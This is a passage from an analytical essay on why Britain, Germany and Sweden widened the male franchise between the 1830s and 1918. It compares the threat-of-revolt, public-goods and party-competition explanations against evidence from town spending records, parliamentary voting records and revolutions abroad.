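Cholera killed 32,000 people in England in 1831–32, 62,000 in 1848–49, 20,000 in 1853–54 and 14,000 in 1866–67. Few doctors yet understood how the disease spread, and most people wrongly blamed foul air from sewers and refuse, but this belief still gave them a reason to build the drains that were needed. William Farr, who compiled the official statistics of deaths, warned in 1838 that epidemics that began in the east end of London spread to the west. Richer voters therefore had their own reasons to want the poor districts cleaned. The dates fit the public-goods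 account only loosely. The first and last epidemics coincided with the reforms of 1832 and 1867, but the worst came while Parliament was refusing the Chartists' demands for a wider vote.

The old town governments were in no position to build sewers. Most boroughs had a corporation whose council chose its own new members and treated the town's property as its own. A Royal Commission that reported in 1835 found corporations letting land cheaply to their own members and spending public money on feasts. At Cambridge, a council member openly defended using corporation property for private profit. The Municipal Corporations Act of 1835 gave ratepayers, who paid the local property tax, the right to elect three quarters of each council, and required councils to spend any surplus for the benefit of the inhabitants. The Act applied at first to about 180 boroughs. Manchester and Birmingham adopted the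 system in 1838, and Bradford in 1847.

Parliament imposed this change on the corporations, so the old councils did not share their power willingly. If any incumbents did, they were the parliamentary voters of 1831. Lizzeri and Persico argue that reformers saw national and local reform as a single project, and cite Joseph Parkes, the secretary of the Royal Commission, who called the 1835 Act "our postscript to the Reform Bills". Parkes wrote that after both Acts had passed, so it is better evidence of how reformers understood what they had done than of why people had voted for it.

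Earlier evidence comes from Lord John Russell, a leading Whig reformer, who told the Commons in 1822 that small electorates produced wasteful government. He compared members' votes on projects he considered wasteful with the size of the places they represented. Members for boroughs with fewer than 500 people had supported the projects by 19 to 1, while those for boroughs with more than 5,000 had opposed them by 66 to 47. The judgment of what was wasteful was Russell's own, and opponents of the government may have been more likely to sit for larger towns. But his argument is close to the model's, and he made it a decade before the Act and eight years before the Swing riots. Much of it was about how reform would improve government, without mentioning what people who lacked the vote would gain.

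After 1832, voters also tended to stay with one party. Before then, someone who had voted Tory was almost as likely to vote Whig as Tory at the next election. The historians Phillips and Wetherell, who found this pattern, interpret it as the end of a system in which votes went to the highest bidder. The fight over reform may also have made people more partisan, which would produce the same pattern without any change in bribery.

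### Where the money went

The share of public spending that went through local government rose from 17 percent in 1790 to 41 percent in 1890, while total government spending, excluding wars, did not grow as a share of national income. Much of the extra local money paid for sewers, filtered water and paved, drained roads, but people who had supported reform in 1832 to get better drains waited a long time for them. Social services took 9 percent of public spending in both 1790 and 1840, and 20 percent by 1890. Towns asked the central government for £11 million in cheap loans for sanitation between 1848 and 1870, and for £84 million between 1871 and 1897.

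By contrast, poor relief, the money that parishes paid to people in need, fell from a peak of 2 percent of national income in 1820 and stayed below 1 percent for most of the rest of the century. In some parishes, poor people had crowded into open meetings and voted for more relief. The Poor Law Amendment Act of 1834 gave richer owners up to six votes each, and parishes needed the consent of two thirds of property owners for any large tax increase. Parliament thus narrowed the vote in the bodies that paid poor relief within two years of widening it in the bodies that would build drains.

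Lizzeri and Persico argue that the fall in poor relief counts against the threat account, because an elite that extended the vote as a promise of money to the poor should have paid them more. They think it also counts against the idea that the elite was steadily coming to accept democratic values. The first objection is strong if the promise was meant for the labourers who rioted, but much weaker if the Act of 1832 was meant to win over middle-class reformers, who paid the local taxes and so benefited when relief fell.

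Acemoglu and Robinson answer that redistribution followed the later reforms. After the Act of 1867, the government recognised trade unions and legalised strikes, which probably raised wages without appearing in any budget. Taxes on income and property also rose after 1870, from a low level, and transfers to the poor grew from the 1890s. Lizzeri and Persico accept that these facts limit what can be inferred from their figures. This timing is what the threat account predicts if workers gained real influence only from 1867, but the account then explains little about redistribution after 1832.

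The expansion of schooling could support either explanation. Parliament made primary schooling compulsory in 1880 and largely free in 1891, and the share of ten-year-olds in full-time education rose from 40 percent in 1870 to 100 percent in 1900. Acemoglu and Robinson treat public education as a transfer from rich to poor. But if employers needed workers who could read, it was also a service incumbents wanted for themselves.

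### What happened when poorer people voted

National totals cannot show whether new voters caused the extra spending, because towns, incomes and medical knowledge were changing at the same time. Comparing towns gives a better test. In 1865 the share of adult men who could vote in municipal elections ranged from 11 percent in the most restrictive borough to 82 percent in the least restrictive. The law was the same everywhere, but officials applied it differently. Many poor tenants paid their rates through their landlords, a practice called compounding, and some towns let these tenants vote while others didn't. National reforms between 1869 and 1878 settled most of these disputes in the tenants' favour and shortened the required period of residence.

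Aidt, Daunton and Dutta (2008), in *The Retrenchment Hypothesis and the Extension of the Franchise*, compared spending on sanitation and other urban improvements in about 75 boroughs in 1868, 1871 and 1886. A wider franchise was associated with lower spending where less than 40 percent of adult men could vote, and with higher spending above that level. They attribute the lower spending to a conflict between what historians call "sanitarists" and "economists". The rich families who ran towns with a narrow franchise were often willing to pay for sewers, but lower-middle-class taxpayers wanted low local taxes and cut spending when they gained control.

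This is nearly the reverse of what Lizzeri and Persico would lead us to expect, which is that admitting the middle class brings better services. Aidt and colleagues have a theory of why some towns admitted more voters than others, in which a town's elite exchanges political influence for tax revenue. An elite that decides for itself will therefore admit people who are willing to pay for what it wants. Admitting the middle class can then benefit everyone, but only if spending rises as a result, and spending falls when a national reform forces the extension on a town. In the published version of 2010, Aidt and colleagues suggest that in the average borough the national reforms may have left some people worse off and nobody better off.

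Chapman, in *Gradual Franchise Extensions and Government Spending in Nineteenth-Century England*, found the opposite pattern with more data, from 150 towns every year from 1867 to 1900. Town councils are a good test because they could not legally spend on education or welfare, so most of their spending went on clean water, sewers and streets. Spending rose as the vote spread from the rich to the middle class, and was highest where about half of adult men could vote. It then fell as poorer men gained the vote, by up to a quarter of what a typical town spent per head. Chapman's explanation is that poor households also had to pay for these services, and an extra shilling for food mattered more to them than to richer voters.

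To check whether the voters were responsible, he compared towns where the reforms of 1869–78 increased the share of poor people in the electorate with towns where they did not. Taxes and spending both grew more slowly in the first group. His earlier *Democratic Reform and Opposition to Government Expenditure* (Chapman 2018) similarly found that a national reform of 1894 lowered councils' spending on infrastructure, most of all where the middle class had been in charge.

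The two studies reach different conclusions about what happens when the middle class gains the vote. Chapman repeated the smaller study's analysis and attributes the difference to his larger and more complete data, which is a good reason to give his curve more weight. He still has to assume that the officials who decided which tenants could vote were not responding to the town's spending plans. This is plausible because the officials worked independently of the councils.

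If Chapman is right, demand for public goods can explain why the vote was extended to the middle class but not why it was extended to the poor. About 29 percent of adult men could vote in municipal elections in 1852, well below the share at which spending peaked, so voters who wanted better drains still had something to gain from admitting more people. By 1869 the typical town had reached that share. Spending on sanitation rose nationally after that date, as Lizzeri and Persico say, but it rose more slowly in the towns that had admitted more poor voters. Their model wrongly assumes that everybody values public services equally.

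Chapman adds that a rich minority might therefore want to give the poor the vote to gain allies against high taxes. An incumbent with that aim would favour a very large extension over a moderate one.

### Taxpayers, votes and police

Incumbents lacked professional police as well as drains. *The Political Economy of Suffrage Reform* (Cox, Fresh and Saiegh 2023) argues that the Whigs extended the vote in 1832 as part of a plan to build a stronger state that taxpayers would be willing to fund. English landowners had long opposed professional police forces because they feared that the king would use them against Parliament. The Whigs removed that danger in stages. The Civil List Act of 1831 put all spending on civil government under Parliament's control, and the Reform Act weakened the hold of the king and his allies on elections. The 1835 Act weakened their hold on the towns and required each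 borough to set up a police force.

Cox and colleagues compare this to a company that gives voting shares to its investors, who will put money into a project more readily if they can stop the managers from misusing it. Property owners mattered to the Whigs because they had money and were too independent for a patron to control. This explains why the Act took the vote away from many poor people who lived outside the boroughs where they voted, and why the electorate shrank in a third of the boroughs that survived. Reformers who only wanted to make favours too expensive would have had no reason to remove anyone.

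Central government's civil spending fell as a share of national income in the twenty years before 1835 and rose over the next twenty. In 81 boroughs that set up police forces in 1836, policing accounted for 23 percent of the following year's budget, which implies that total spending rose by about 30 percent.

Cox and colleagues also interpret the Swing riots differently. Landowners had to deal with rioters at their own expense, by serving in part-time cavalry units and paying for private prosecutions, so they may have supported the Whigs to get better policing. After 1835, towns where the authorities had caught at least one rioter within 10 km spent about 8 pence a head on police, compared with about 6 pence elsewhere. MPs for counties with more rioting were also more likely to help bring down the Tory government in November 1830, although the leader of the Tory rebels opposed parliamentary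 reform. Places near more riots did not send Parliament more petitions for reform, though we might expect them to have done so if the riots had made people want to make concessions.

The evidence on police spending is weaker than the evidence on election results. The 2-pence difference is barely distinguishable from chance in the main comparison, though it is clearer for towns that had seen more than a handful of arrests. Among the counties that set up forces around 1840, spending was unrelated to earlier rioting. Cox and colleagues acknowledge that candidates did not actively discuss police reform in the 1831 election. London had had a professional force since 1829, under the old franchise, with an official whose accounts Parliament checked every year, so a wider vote was not the only way to reassure people who feared the king. The argument explains what Whig leaders were trying to build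 more convincingly than it explains what voters thought they were choosing.

If it is right about the leaders, the reform left the labourers who rioted worse off, because the new Parliament soon made relief harder to get and the towns had police to keep them in order.

### Whom the public-goods account leaves out

In Lizzeri and Persico's model, the excluded group needs no leverage to get the vote, so this account is the most promising of the four for a group that can neither revolt nor bargain. But the model does require new voters to turn out and to want the same services as existing voters. In Cox, Fresh and Saiegh's version, they must also pay taxes.

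The existing voters are pursuing their own ends and need not care whether the new voters benefit. Their support lasts only as long as the shared interest does. Ratepayers who wanted clean water stood to gain from the votes of other ratepayers, but not from those of people on poor relief, whom the law barred from voting until 1917.

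## Britain's 1867 reform and the contest between parties

Chapman's town records suggest that voters who wanted drains had little reason to admit poorer men, so the Second Reform Act of 1867 needs another explanation. The Act gave the vote to male householders in the boroughs of England and Wales who had lived there for a year and paid their local rates. According to Acemoglu and Robinson, the electorate grew from 1.4 million to 2.52 million, and working-class men became the majority in every urban constituency. A minority Conservative government passed the Act a year after the party had helped defeat a Liberal bill that would have given the vote to far fewer people.

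### How a small reform became a large one

Governments had introduced reform bills in 1852, 1854, 1859 and 1860, and none had passed. Saunders (2011), in *Democracy and the Vote in British Politics, 1848–1867*, argues that few members of Parliament still opposed all change, but they could not agree on how much they wanted. Each scheme would have produced a different electorate and helped a different party. Members also shared a difficult aim, which Saunders sums up as "reform" without "democracy". They were willing to admit some working men, but not so many that one class could outvote all the others. They also wanted a "resting place", a rule they could defend when the next group asked for the vote.

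The Liberal bill of 1866 lowered the borough qualification from property with a rental value of £10 a year to £7, and anyone could ask why the line should not be £6. William Gladstone, who led for the government in the Commons, relied partly on a moral argument. In 1864 he had said that any man who was not unfit or dangerous was "morally entitled to come within the pale of the Constitution". His example was the Lancashire mill workers, who had stayed patient and orderly when the American Civil War cut off their cotton and their wages. Robert Lowe, a leader of the Liberal rebels known as Adullamites, replied that the poorest existing voters were already ignorant, drunken and easy to bribe.

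The bill fell in June 1866 over Lord Dunkellin's proposal to measure a house by its value for local taxation instead of its rent. That value was lower, so the change would have shut out about 60,000 of the men the bill was meant to admit. The government lost the vote by 11, with 44 Liberals against it, and resigned. Carlisle suggests in *On the Second Reform Act, 1867* that many members did not understand the details they were voting on.

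Lord Derby became prime minister, with Benjamin Disraeli leading in the Commons, where about 290 Conservatives faced 360 opponents. In February 1867 Disraeli offered a set of general resolutions, and then a bill that the cabinet had reportedly agreed in ten minutes, but both failed. His bill of 18 March dropped the fixed threshold and would give a vote to any man who had lived in a borough for two years and paid his rates in person. To offset these new voters, it would give a second vote to householders who paid a certain amount of direct tax, and create extra qualifications for graduates, professional men and people with savings. Disraeli said that the ratepaying rule would add 237,000 voters and that the safeguards would add 305,000 counterbalancing votes.

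Over the next four months the Commons removed the safeguards. It cut the residence period to one year, dropped the extra qualifications and nearly all the second votes, and gave some lodgers the vote. It rejected John Stuart Mill's amendment to include women. The largest change came on 17 May, when Grosvenor Hodgkinson, a Liberal backbencher, proposed abolishing compounding. Compounders paid their rates through their landlords rather than in person, so Disraeli's bill excluded them. The old law had also kept most of them off the register. In the London parish of St Giles in 1865, only five of the 4,921 compounders whose property qualified had the vote.

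Disraeli accepted Hodgkinson's amendment the same evening, in a thinly attended House and without consulting the cabinet. The Commons never voted on the finished scheme as a whole. The amendment gave the vote to about half a million men. The number of borough voters rose from around 515,000 in 1865–66 to more than 1,250,000 in 1871, and Carlisle reports an estimate that the Act created more than three times as many voters as Disraeli's original bill would have.

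### What the Conservatives stood to gain

Himmelfarb (1966), in *The Politics of Democracy*, rejects historians' older explanations of the Act, which treated it either as the natural result of social progress or as a concession that organised workers had won from a reluctant ruling class. She objects that both make the outcome look inevitable, when the record shows muddled improvisation and chance. Acemoglu and Robinson cite her as a proponent of the party-competition account, in which Disraeli gave working men the vote because he expected them to be grateful to the Conservatives.

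In his last speech on the bill, in July, Disraeli claimed that the great body of working people had more sympathy with Tory values than the skilled workers did. But by then the bill had lost its safeguards. In March he had asked for second votes for the better-off, which his party would hardly have needed if it trusted poor householders to vote Conservative. His claim looks more like a defence of what had happened than a plan.

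Saunders attributes a different and more plausible aim to Disraeli. By resisting reform in 1832, the Tories had acquired a reputation for distrusting the people, and a second Liberal reform act would have confirmed it. If the Conservatives passed a more generous one, they could present themselves as the national party. On this reading, Disraeli needed his party to get the credit for reform, but he did not need to believe that the new voters were already Conservatives.

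In Llavador and Oxoby's formal version of the party-competition account, the outcome depends on three conditions:

1. The elite is divided over economic policy.
2. Landowners are not politically strong.
3. There are enough industrial workers to matter.

When all three conditions hold, the franchise widens and the economy grows. If either of the first two fails, the country remains a stagnant autocracy. If only the third fails, the vote spreads but in a way that holds back growth. The argument draws on the histories of eleven countries.

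Britain in 1867 had many industrial workers, and its elite had split in the 1840s over the Corn Laws, which taxed imported grain to the benefit of landowners. It is less clear why the Conservatives, the landowners' party, gave industrial workers the vote. The Liberal majority in the Commons partly explains this, since a Liberal moved the amendment that admitted the most men. But many Liberals had shown a year earlier that they did not want those voters either.

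Himmelfarb mentions another theory in a note, that each party gave away votes that belonged to the other. The Conservatives enfranchised urban workers in 1867, and the Liberals enfranchised farm labourers in 1884. She objects that farm labourers tended to vote as their Conservative landlords did. She adds that plausible but contradictory theories of this kind are suspiciously easy to construct. Her warning applies to any explanation based on party advantage, because almost any choice of new voters can look like a clever calculation afterwards.

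### Losing the election

Acemoglu and Robinson make three objections to the party-competition account of 1867. First, the Conservatives lost the 1868 election, the first open to the new voters, though Acemoglu and Robinson accept that a party can aim to win and fail. They put more weight on where the new voters lived. The electorate grew by 145 percent in the boroughs, where the Conservatives were weak, and by only 45 percent in the counties, where they were strong. Finally, between 1859 and 1865 Derby and the Liberal prime minister, Lord Palmerston, colluded to keep the franchise out of parliamentary debate, which is not how parties competing for new supporters behave.

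The figures for boroughs and counties are less damaging than they look, because seats, rather than national vote totals, decide elections. Suppose there are six borough seats and four county seats, each with 1,000 voters. The Liberals have 60 percent of the vote in every borough and the Conservatives have 60 percent in every county, so the Liberals win six seats to four. If the borough electorates then grow by 145 percent and the county electorates by 45 percent, and the new voters divide as the old ones did, the Conservative share of all votes falls from 48 to 46 percent, but the seat count stays the same. If Parliament also moved one seat from the counties to the boroughs, the Liberals would win seven to three.

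The Conservatives therefore had more to fear from a redistribution of seats than from extra voters in places they already lost. The Act of 1867 moved few seats, and Acemoglu and Robinson themselves call this Disraeli's one triumph. The historian Theodore Hoppen, whom Carlisle quotes, thinks Disraeli's goal was "to construct a system in which Conservative voters counted for more". The example assumes that new borough voters were no more Liberal than the old ones. If they were more Liberal, the Conservatives would have lost boroughs they had held narrowly.

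Another reply to the objections is that the Conservatives could not realistically block reform. Maurice Cowling argued in a 1967 book on the Act's passage that Conservative members backed Disraeli because the Liberals might otherwise carry reform on their own terms. Acemoglu and Robinson agree, describing the contest as an "endgame" in which both parties saw a wider franchise as unavoidable and tried to shape it.

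This changes how to measure the electoral gain, E, in the inequality for comparing cases. Suppose, using invented figures, that the Conservatives hold 290 seats and expect 280 after their own reform and 260 after a Liberal one. Their own bill loses them ten seats compared with no reform, but leaves them twenty better off if a Liberal reform is certain to follow its failure. If the chance of a Liberal reform is p, they can expect 290 − 30p seats from doing nothing, which is less than 280 whenever p is above one third. A party can therefore have good electoral reasons to pass a reform that loses it seats if it thinks the other side is reasonably likely to pass one otherwise.

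How much party competition explains depends on why reform looked likely. Acemoglu and Robinson point to mounting social pressure, which would make party rivalry a detail within the threat account. Party competition would explain more if the Liberals' own promises had made reform hard to avoid.

### Hyde Park

After the Liberal bill failed, the Reform League, a largely working-class organisation, called a meeting in London's Hyde Park for 23 July 1866. The authorities shut the gates, but a crowd of perhaps 200,000 forced its way in, and three days of disorder followed. Some reports mention one death and many injuries, while others describe little harm except to the flowers. Huge meetings in the northern cities and Glasgow that autumn caused very little trouble. A financial crisis, a slump and an outbreak of cholera also made members of Parliament more nervous.

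Royden Harrison made the strongest case that this agitation decided the matter. In *Before the Socialists* (1965) he focused on a later meeting in Hyde Park on 6 May 1867, which the government first banned and then allowed. He saw this as a surrender that foreshadowed the one on reform. The working class, he wrote, had reached the point where it was "safe to concede its enfranchisement and dangerous to withhold it".

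Himmelfarb thinks Harrison makes far too much of a minor incident. She argues that the government had let its change of mind be known at least two days before the meeting and had decided on reform long before that. She is right that it had decided early to bring in a bill, but the March bill excluded compounders, and Disraeli admitted them on 17 May, eleven days after the meeting. The dates therefore leave room for Harrison's view, but they also fit a parliamentary explanation. Gladstone had just given up his demand for a fixed threshold and spoken for Hodgkinson's amendment, and a minority government that resisted a united opposition was likely to lose.

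Saunders gives the most convincing judgment. He concludes that the campaigns kept reform on the agenda in 1867 and made further delay impossible, but that Parliament decided how far it went. One of his reasons is that, unlike in 1831, there was no general election in 1866 or 1867, so the argument stayed mostly inside the House of Commons. Unlike Cowling, who treated Parliament as a closed world, Saunders thinks members paid attention to newspapers, foreign examples and opinion in their home towns.

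He also shows how party rivalry helped make reform unavoidable. Many Liberal candidates had promised to lower the borough qualification. In 1859 the Liberals had brought down a Conservative government on the grounds that its reform bill was too timid, then failed to pass one themselves. By 1866 their opponents could accuse them of breaking their word. This made Gladstone determined to force a decision, and made Liberals reluctant in 1867 to bring down another Conservative government while it was trying to pass a reform bill.

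On this evidence, popular pressure does more to explain why an Act passed in 1867, while the contest in Parliament does more to explain why it extended the vote so far. Neither party's leaders had planned such a large electorate. This is encouraging for excluded groups, because party rivalry can extend the vote further than most incumbents want. But rivalry helped borough householders because both parties would soon need their votes.

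The moral argument for giving working men the vote had much less effect. Reformers made it most fully in 1866, in support of the bill that failed. In May 1867 Lowe observed that nobody talked about skilled labour any more. Members did care about character when they discussed ratepaying, but they thought a man who paid his own rates was independent and thrifty, and that was a reason to keep compounders out.

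### Whether the vote calmed the towns

The Act might still have been a sensible way to prevent unrest, whatever the motives behind it. Marcucci, Rohner and Saia (2023), in *Ballot or Bullet*, tested this with newspaper reports of riots and disturbances in 184 boroughs, month by month through 1868 and 1869. They predicted each borough's gain in voters from the rents paid there before the reform, because boroughs that gained many voters may have differed from the others in ways that affected unrest. Towns with many homes somewhat below the old £10 line gained more voters, and the number of such homes probably had little to do with how restless a town was.

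In a borough where the electorate roughly doubled, the average increase, the chance of a reported disturbance in any month fell by about 12 percentage points, or half its usual level. The effect began with the 1868 election, when the new voters could first take part, and not when the Act passed, which suggests that people did not trust the new law until they had used it. Marcucci and colleagues found no rise in public spending over the period. This fits the commitment problem quite well, since the towns grew calmer before any increase in spending.

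These findings cover the Act's effects over only two years. Ministers in 1867 could not have known what those effects would be, and even if the Act calmed the towns, they may have passed it for other reasons.

### What members of Parliament wanted

The speeches and letters that historians rely on come mostly from party leaders. Basu and colleagues instead used the voting records of 4,077 members of Parliament to estimate what share of adult men each wanted to have the vote. The estimates below come from their 2022 discussion paper, which covers 300 votes on the franchise between 1830 and 1918. A journal version appeared in *World Politics* in 2026, according to *JProf. Chitralekha Basu, PhD*, a page kept by ECONtribute, the German research group that issued the discussion paper.

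The method assumes that each member has a preferred share of men who should be able to vote, and chooses whichever option is closer to it. In July 1839, when 19.4 percent of men could vote, the Commons voted on the Chartists' petition for votes for all men, which would have raised the share to about 99 percent. The midpoint is 59.2 percent, so the 46 members who voted yes must have preferred a share above that, and the 235 who voted no a share below it. In March 1909 the Commons voted on a similar proposal when 59.7 percent of men could already vote, which puts the midpoint at 79.35 percent.

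The midpoints allow comparisons between members who never sat together. Someone who voted no in 1839 preferred a figure below 59.2 percent, so he would also have voted no in 1909. Someone who voted yes in 1909 would have voted yes in 1839. But a member who voted no in 1909 might have preferred 70 percent or 10 percent, so the method assigns him no vote for 1839. Basu and colleagues filled in hypothetical votes this way for the 34 of the 300 votes where they could calculate how many men each proposal would admit. Only 217 members voted inconsistently on these key votes. A statistical model then combined each member's real and hypothetical votes into one preferred percentage for his whole career.

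From the 1840s to the 1910s, Liberals preferred a male franchise more than 50 percentage points wider than Conservatives did, with other differences between members held constant. The typical Liberal's preferred franchise passed 60 percent of men in the 1850s and 80 percent by 1884, while the typical Conservative's hardly changed in the nineteenth century. Even the most liberal quarter of Conservatives did not prefer a wider franchise than the one in force in 1867 until after 1906. On these estimates, at least three quarters of the party that passed the Second Reform Act would have preferred a smaller electorate than it created. This is hard to reconcile with the view that Conservatives were eagerly recruiting new supporters, but fits the view that they were limiting the damage.

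The Liberal figures are harder to believe. They imply that the typical Liberal wanted over 60 percent of men to have the vote. Only about 33 percent had it after 1867, and Saunders describes Liberals who feared that even a modest extension would let one class swamp the rest. The method may exaggerate, because a vote for a small extension shows only that a member wanted more than the midpoint between the existing electorate and the proposed one. The estimate of how much more depends on a few votes about large extensions and on the statistical model.

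### Unequal constituencies

Basu and colleagues also asked why members of the same party differed over the franchise. They used census records of men's occupations to estimate earnings inequality in each constituency. Among members of the same Parliament, Liberals from very unequal constituencies preferred a franchise 9 points narrower than Liberals from relatively equal ones did, and for Conservatives the difference was 13.3 points. When the comparison also includes changes over time, the differences are 17.9 and 21.4 points, but these larger figures may reflect other changes that happened as earnings became more equal.

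The explanation starts from Meltzer and Richard's model, in which poorer voters want higher taxes. The wider the gap between old and new voters, the harder it is for a Liberal to please both. If he moves towards the new voters, he loses middle-class supporters, and if he doesn't, a more radical candidate may stand against him. Existing voters would bear most of the tax and might punish a Conservative for it.

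In Acemoglu and Robinson's revolution model, inequality makes an extension of the vote more likely, but Basu and colleagues find that MPs from more unequal constituencies were less willing to support one. Both results can be true if the fear of revolt was national, because differences between constituencies would then reflect only how much local voters stood to lose. Even so, high inequality is not straightforward evidence that the threat of revolt led to reform.

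Basu and colleagues think their results count against three explanations. The first is that politicians extend the vote whenever they expect the newcomers to support them. Liberals did expect this support, but they held back where they would lose existing voters by adding new ones. The second is Llavador and Oxoby's explanation that the main conflict was between agriculture and industry. Basu and colleagues would then expect more opposition in farming constituencies, which they did not consistently find. The third is Lizzeri and Persico's view that better public services were a cause of reform, which Basu and colleagues reject because they regard those services as a consequence of it.

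The first two criticisms rest on their estimates and weaken the simple versions of the party-competition account, but still leave party a role. The third is mostly interpretation. They did not measure what voters thought about drains or schools, and they found that members for densely populated constituencies wanted a slightly wider franchise, as Lizzeri and Persico would predict.

The study is least able to test moral persuasion. It gives each member a single preference for life, so the overall preferences of the Commons can change only when new members replace old ones. Gladstone opposed reform as a young man in the 1830s and championed it in the 1860s, but the study assigns him the same preference throughout. The estimates could miss a good deal of persuasion among sitting members.

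The First World War changed many MPs' minds about the franchise. Until 1914, MPs' estimated preferences predicted their votes on the franchise well, accounting for nearly 80 percent of the variation in one 1914 vote. In June 1917, when the Commons was deciding whether nearly all men should have the vote, they accounted for about half. Most English and Welsh Conservatives who had not supported the 1909 reform bill now voted for near-universal male suffrage.

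Basu and colleagues attribute the change to the growing political risk of denying people the vote. The government had introduced conscription in 1916, and in the spring of 1917 it faced strikes while revolution broke out in Russia. Their explanation is close to the threat account, and the change is the clearest sign in their data that outside pressure moved Conservatives. But members who had come to think that conscripted men had earned a vote would have voted the same way.

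## Germany, Sweden and comparisons across countries

Workers with more leverage did not always gain political power sooner. When working men became the majority of voters in Britain's urban constituencies in 1867, the country had no strong socialist party and its trade unions had little influence. By the end of the century, Germany had the largest and best-organised workers' movement in Europe, and its Social Democratic Party was by far the continent's largest party of the left. Yet German workers could not vote a government out of office until after the First World War.

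### Insurance instead of power in Germany

After the revolutions of 1848, nearly all the German states let more people take part in politics, but a landed elite stayed in control. From 1871 every man over 25 could vote for the parliament of the new German Empire, but that parliament could not appoint ministers or discuss foreign policy, and landlords controlled how people voted in the countryside. In the 1880s Bismarck introduced state insurance for workers. The historian Williamson, whom Acemoglu and Robinson quote, says its main aim was "to avoid revolution through timely social reform".

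Acemoglu and Robinson's model predicts this outcome. In the model, payments can prevent a revolt only if the threat of one returns more often than a threshold, q*. The German labour movement was a permanent organisation, so if the government had stopped the payments in a quiet year, the movement could still have caused trouble the next year. Workers therefore had some reason to trust that the payments would continue.

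The model also gives a possible reason the arrangement might not last. In a version with economic growth, the rich invest and the poor cannot afford to, so inequality rises and q* rises with it. In the numerical example for 1832, each rich person owned nine times as much as each poor person and q* was 0.72. If the rich own eleven times as much, q* is about 0.85, and an elite that faces a threat in four years out of five could no longer keep power by paying the poor.

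The military collapse of 1918 explains the timing of Germany's reform better than rising inequality does. The share of income going to the richest 5 percent rose from 28 percent in the 1870s to 32 percent in the 1890s, but it had stopped rising before 1914. With army units in revolt and the economy failing, the old elite accepted a parliamentary republic to avoid a revolution while giving up as little as possible. Party advantage explains little, since even the Social Democrats expected a wider suffrage to help parties to their left.

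The threshold is less sharp than the original paper claimed. Acemoglu and Robinson later corrected the proposition that contains it, and the correction drew a published comment, *Democratization as a Continuous Choice* (2020). The example shows one way in which the proposition can fail:

1. Suppose the threat returns every other year, so q is 0.5. This is below q*, and the elite is supposed to extend the vote at once.
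2. If the poor expect to get the vote at the next threat, a full payment now is worth about 17.3 to them. A revolt is worth 16, so they take the money and wait.
3. The elite therefore has a reason to pay now and put off the extension. It cannot do so every time, because the poor would stop expecting the vote and would revolt.

In the example, this happens whenever q is between about 0.21 and 0.72, and the model then no longer predicts that the elite will extend the vote at the first threat. The prediction for Germany still holds because it concerns values of q above that range.

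Other objections are harder to answer. In *Conquered or Granted?*, Adam Przeworski points out that Germany had a broad male franchise from unification, so Acemoglu and Robinson have to argue that this franchise was ineffective. That is reasonable for a parliament that could not choose ministers, but it makes their case depend on what counts as having the vote. He also cites the economic historian Peter Lindert, who found that Bismarck's insurance redistributed very little. It could therefore have bought off only people who had little to gain from revolt. The government may have relied on repression instead, which the model leaves out.

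Russia provides a closer test of the idea that frequent unrest makes concessions of power less likely. In *Collective Action and Representation in Autocracies*, Castañeda Dower, Finkel and colleagues (2016) studied the local self-government that the tsarist regime introduced during the Great Reforms. They found that peasants received less representation in districts where unrest had been more frequent in the preceding years. Because the records of unrest are imperfect, they also used the historical extent of serfdom to predict where unrest would occur. The finding fits the revolution model and contradicts several rival theories. But the pattern of redistribution afterwards did not fit the commitment mechanism, so the model may predict the effect of frequent unrest correctly but explain it wrongly.

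### Sweden's Conservatives give way twice

Sweden's first Liberal government fell in 1906 after it failed to pass a law giving all men the vote. The Conservatives under Arvid Lindman then passed their own version, which took effect in 1909. It gave all men the vote for one house of parliament but kept the vote for the other house limited to taxpayers, some of whom had more than one vote. Strikes and demonstrations for the suffrage preceded the reform.

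Lindman's position resembled Disraeli's in 1867. His Conservative party did not expect the new voters to be grateful, but it preferred its own reform to a Liberal one. Acemoglu and Robinson call this damage limitation under mounting social pressure. That pressure gave the Conservatives a reason to pass a reform, and their electoral interests determined its terms. The reform was a weak commitment to the new voters because the Conservatives could still use the upper house to block what those voters wanted.

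In 1917 a coalition of Liberals and Social Democrats in Sweden proposed full male suffrage, and the Conservative-dominated house of parliament rejected it. A year later Sweden was in a severe economic crisis, revolution had broken out in Russia, and the German monarchy had fallen. By November 1918 workers' protests were so large that the Conservatives and the upper classes saw them as a revolutionary threat. The government announced the reform in December.

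The two left-wing parties stood to gain from new voters, which explains why they proposed the reform but not why the Conservatives gave way. The Conservatives' electoral interests can hardly have changed in a year, and a year is also a short time for a party to change its mind about justice, but the protests and the news from abroad did change.

### Revolutions in other countries

Sweden stayed out of the war and had no revolution, but events abroad helped bring about its reform. Aidt and Jensen used this kind of influence to test the threat account. The dates of revolutions elsewhere are known, and news of a successful one can convince an elite that it is in danger at home too.

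In March 1848, the Danish king watched revolution spread across central Europe. On the 18th, he promised reform to the crowds outside his palace, before any revolution had broken out in Copenhagen. Aidt and Jensen's model does not predict reform in every such case, because an elite that can repress people easily and effectively, or that has a lot to lose from democracy, will use force instead.

They counted an event as a revolution if at least two armed groups with substantial popular support each controlled important parts of the state for a month or more. They found 42 in Europe between 1820 and 1938, and used the 16 largest in their main tests. For each country and year, they added up the revolutions in other countries. Some versions gave more weight to nearby countries or to those with related languages. They then asked two questions about the franchise for the lower house.

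In 12 western European countries, one more revolution abroad was associated with an increase of nearly two percentage points in the share of men who could vote, after allowing for income, education, urbanisation, war and other differences. The long-run increase was around 30 points, because an electorate that grows in one year tends to stay larger in later years.

In the analysis of when reforms happened, one more revolution raised the odds of a major suffrage reform in the same year by 75 percent. If a country's chance of reform in an ordinary year was 5 percent, this would raise it to about 8 percent. The effect was smaller but still present in a wider sample of up to 21 countries that included Russia and parts of the Balkans.

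Nearer revolutions had larger effects, as the theory predicts. On one set of estimates, a revolution 500 km away added about 2.4 points to the electorate, and one 1,500 km away added about half a point. The order of events also fits the theory, since in 1820, 1830 and 1848 the revolutions came before the reforms everywhere except Switzerland, where a new constitution was already under way. Aidt and Jensen calculate that unmeasured differences between countries would have to matter at least two and a half times as much as the measured ones to explain the whole result.

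However, the sample is effectively smaller than the number of observations. The 16 main events fall in only nine separate years, most of them in 1820, 1830, 1848 and the period around the First World War, when many other things were changing across Europe. The results also depend on what counts as an extension. Aidt and Jensen record a German reform in 1871, but Acemoglu and Robinson think Germany became a democracy only in 1919.

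### Strikes, wars and motives

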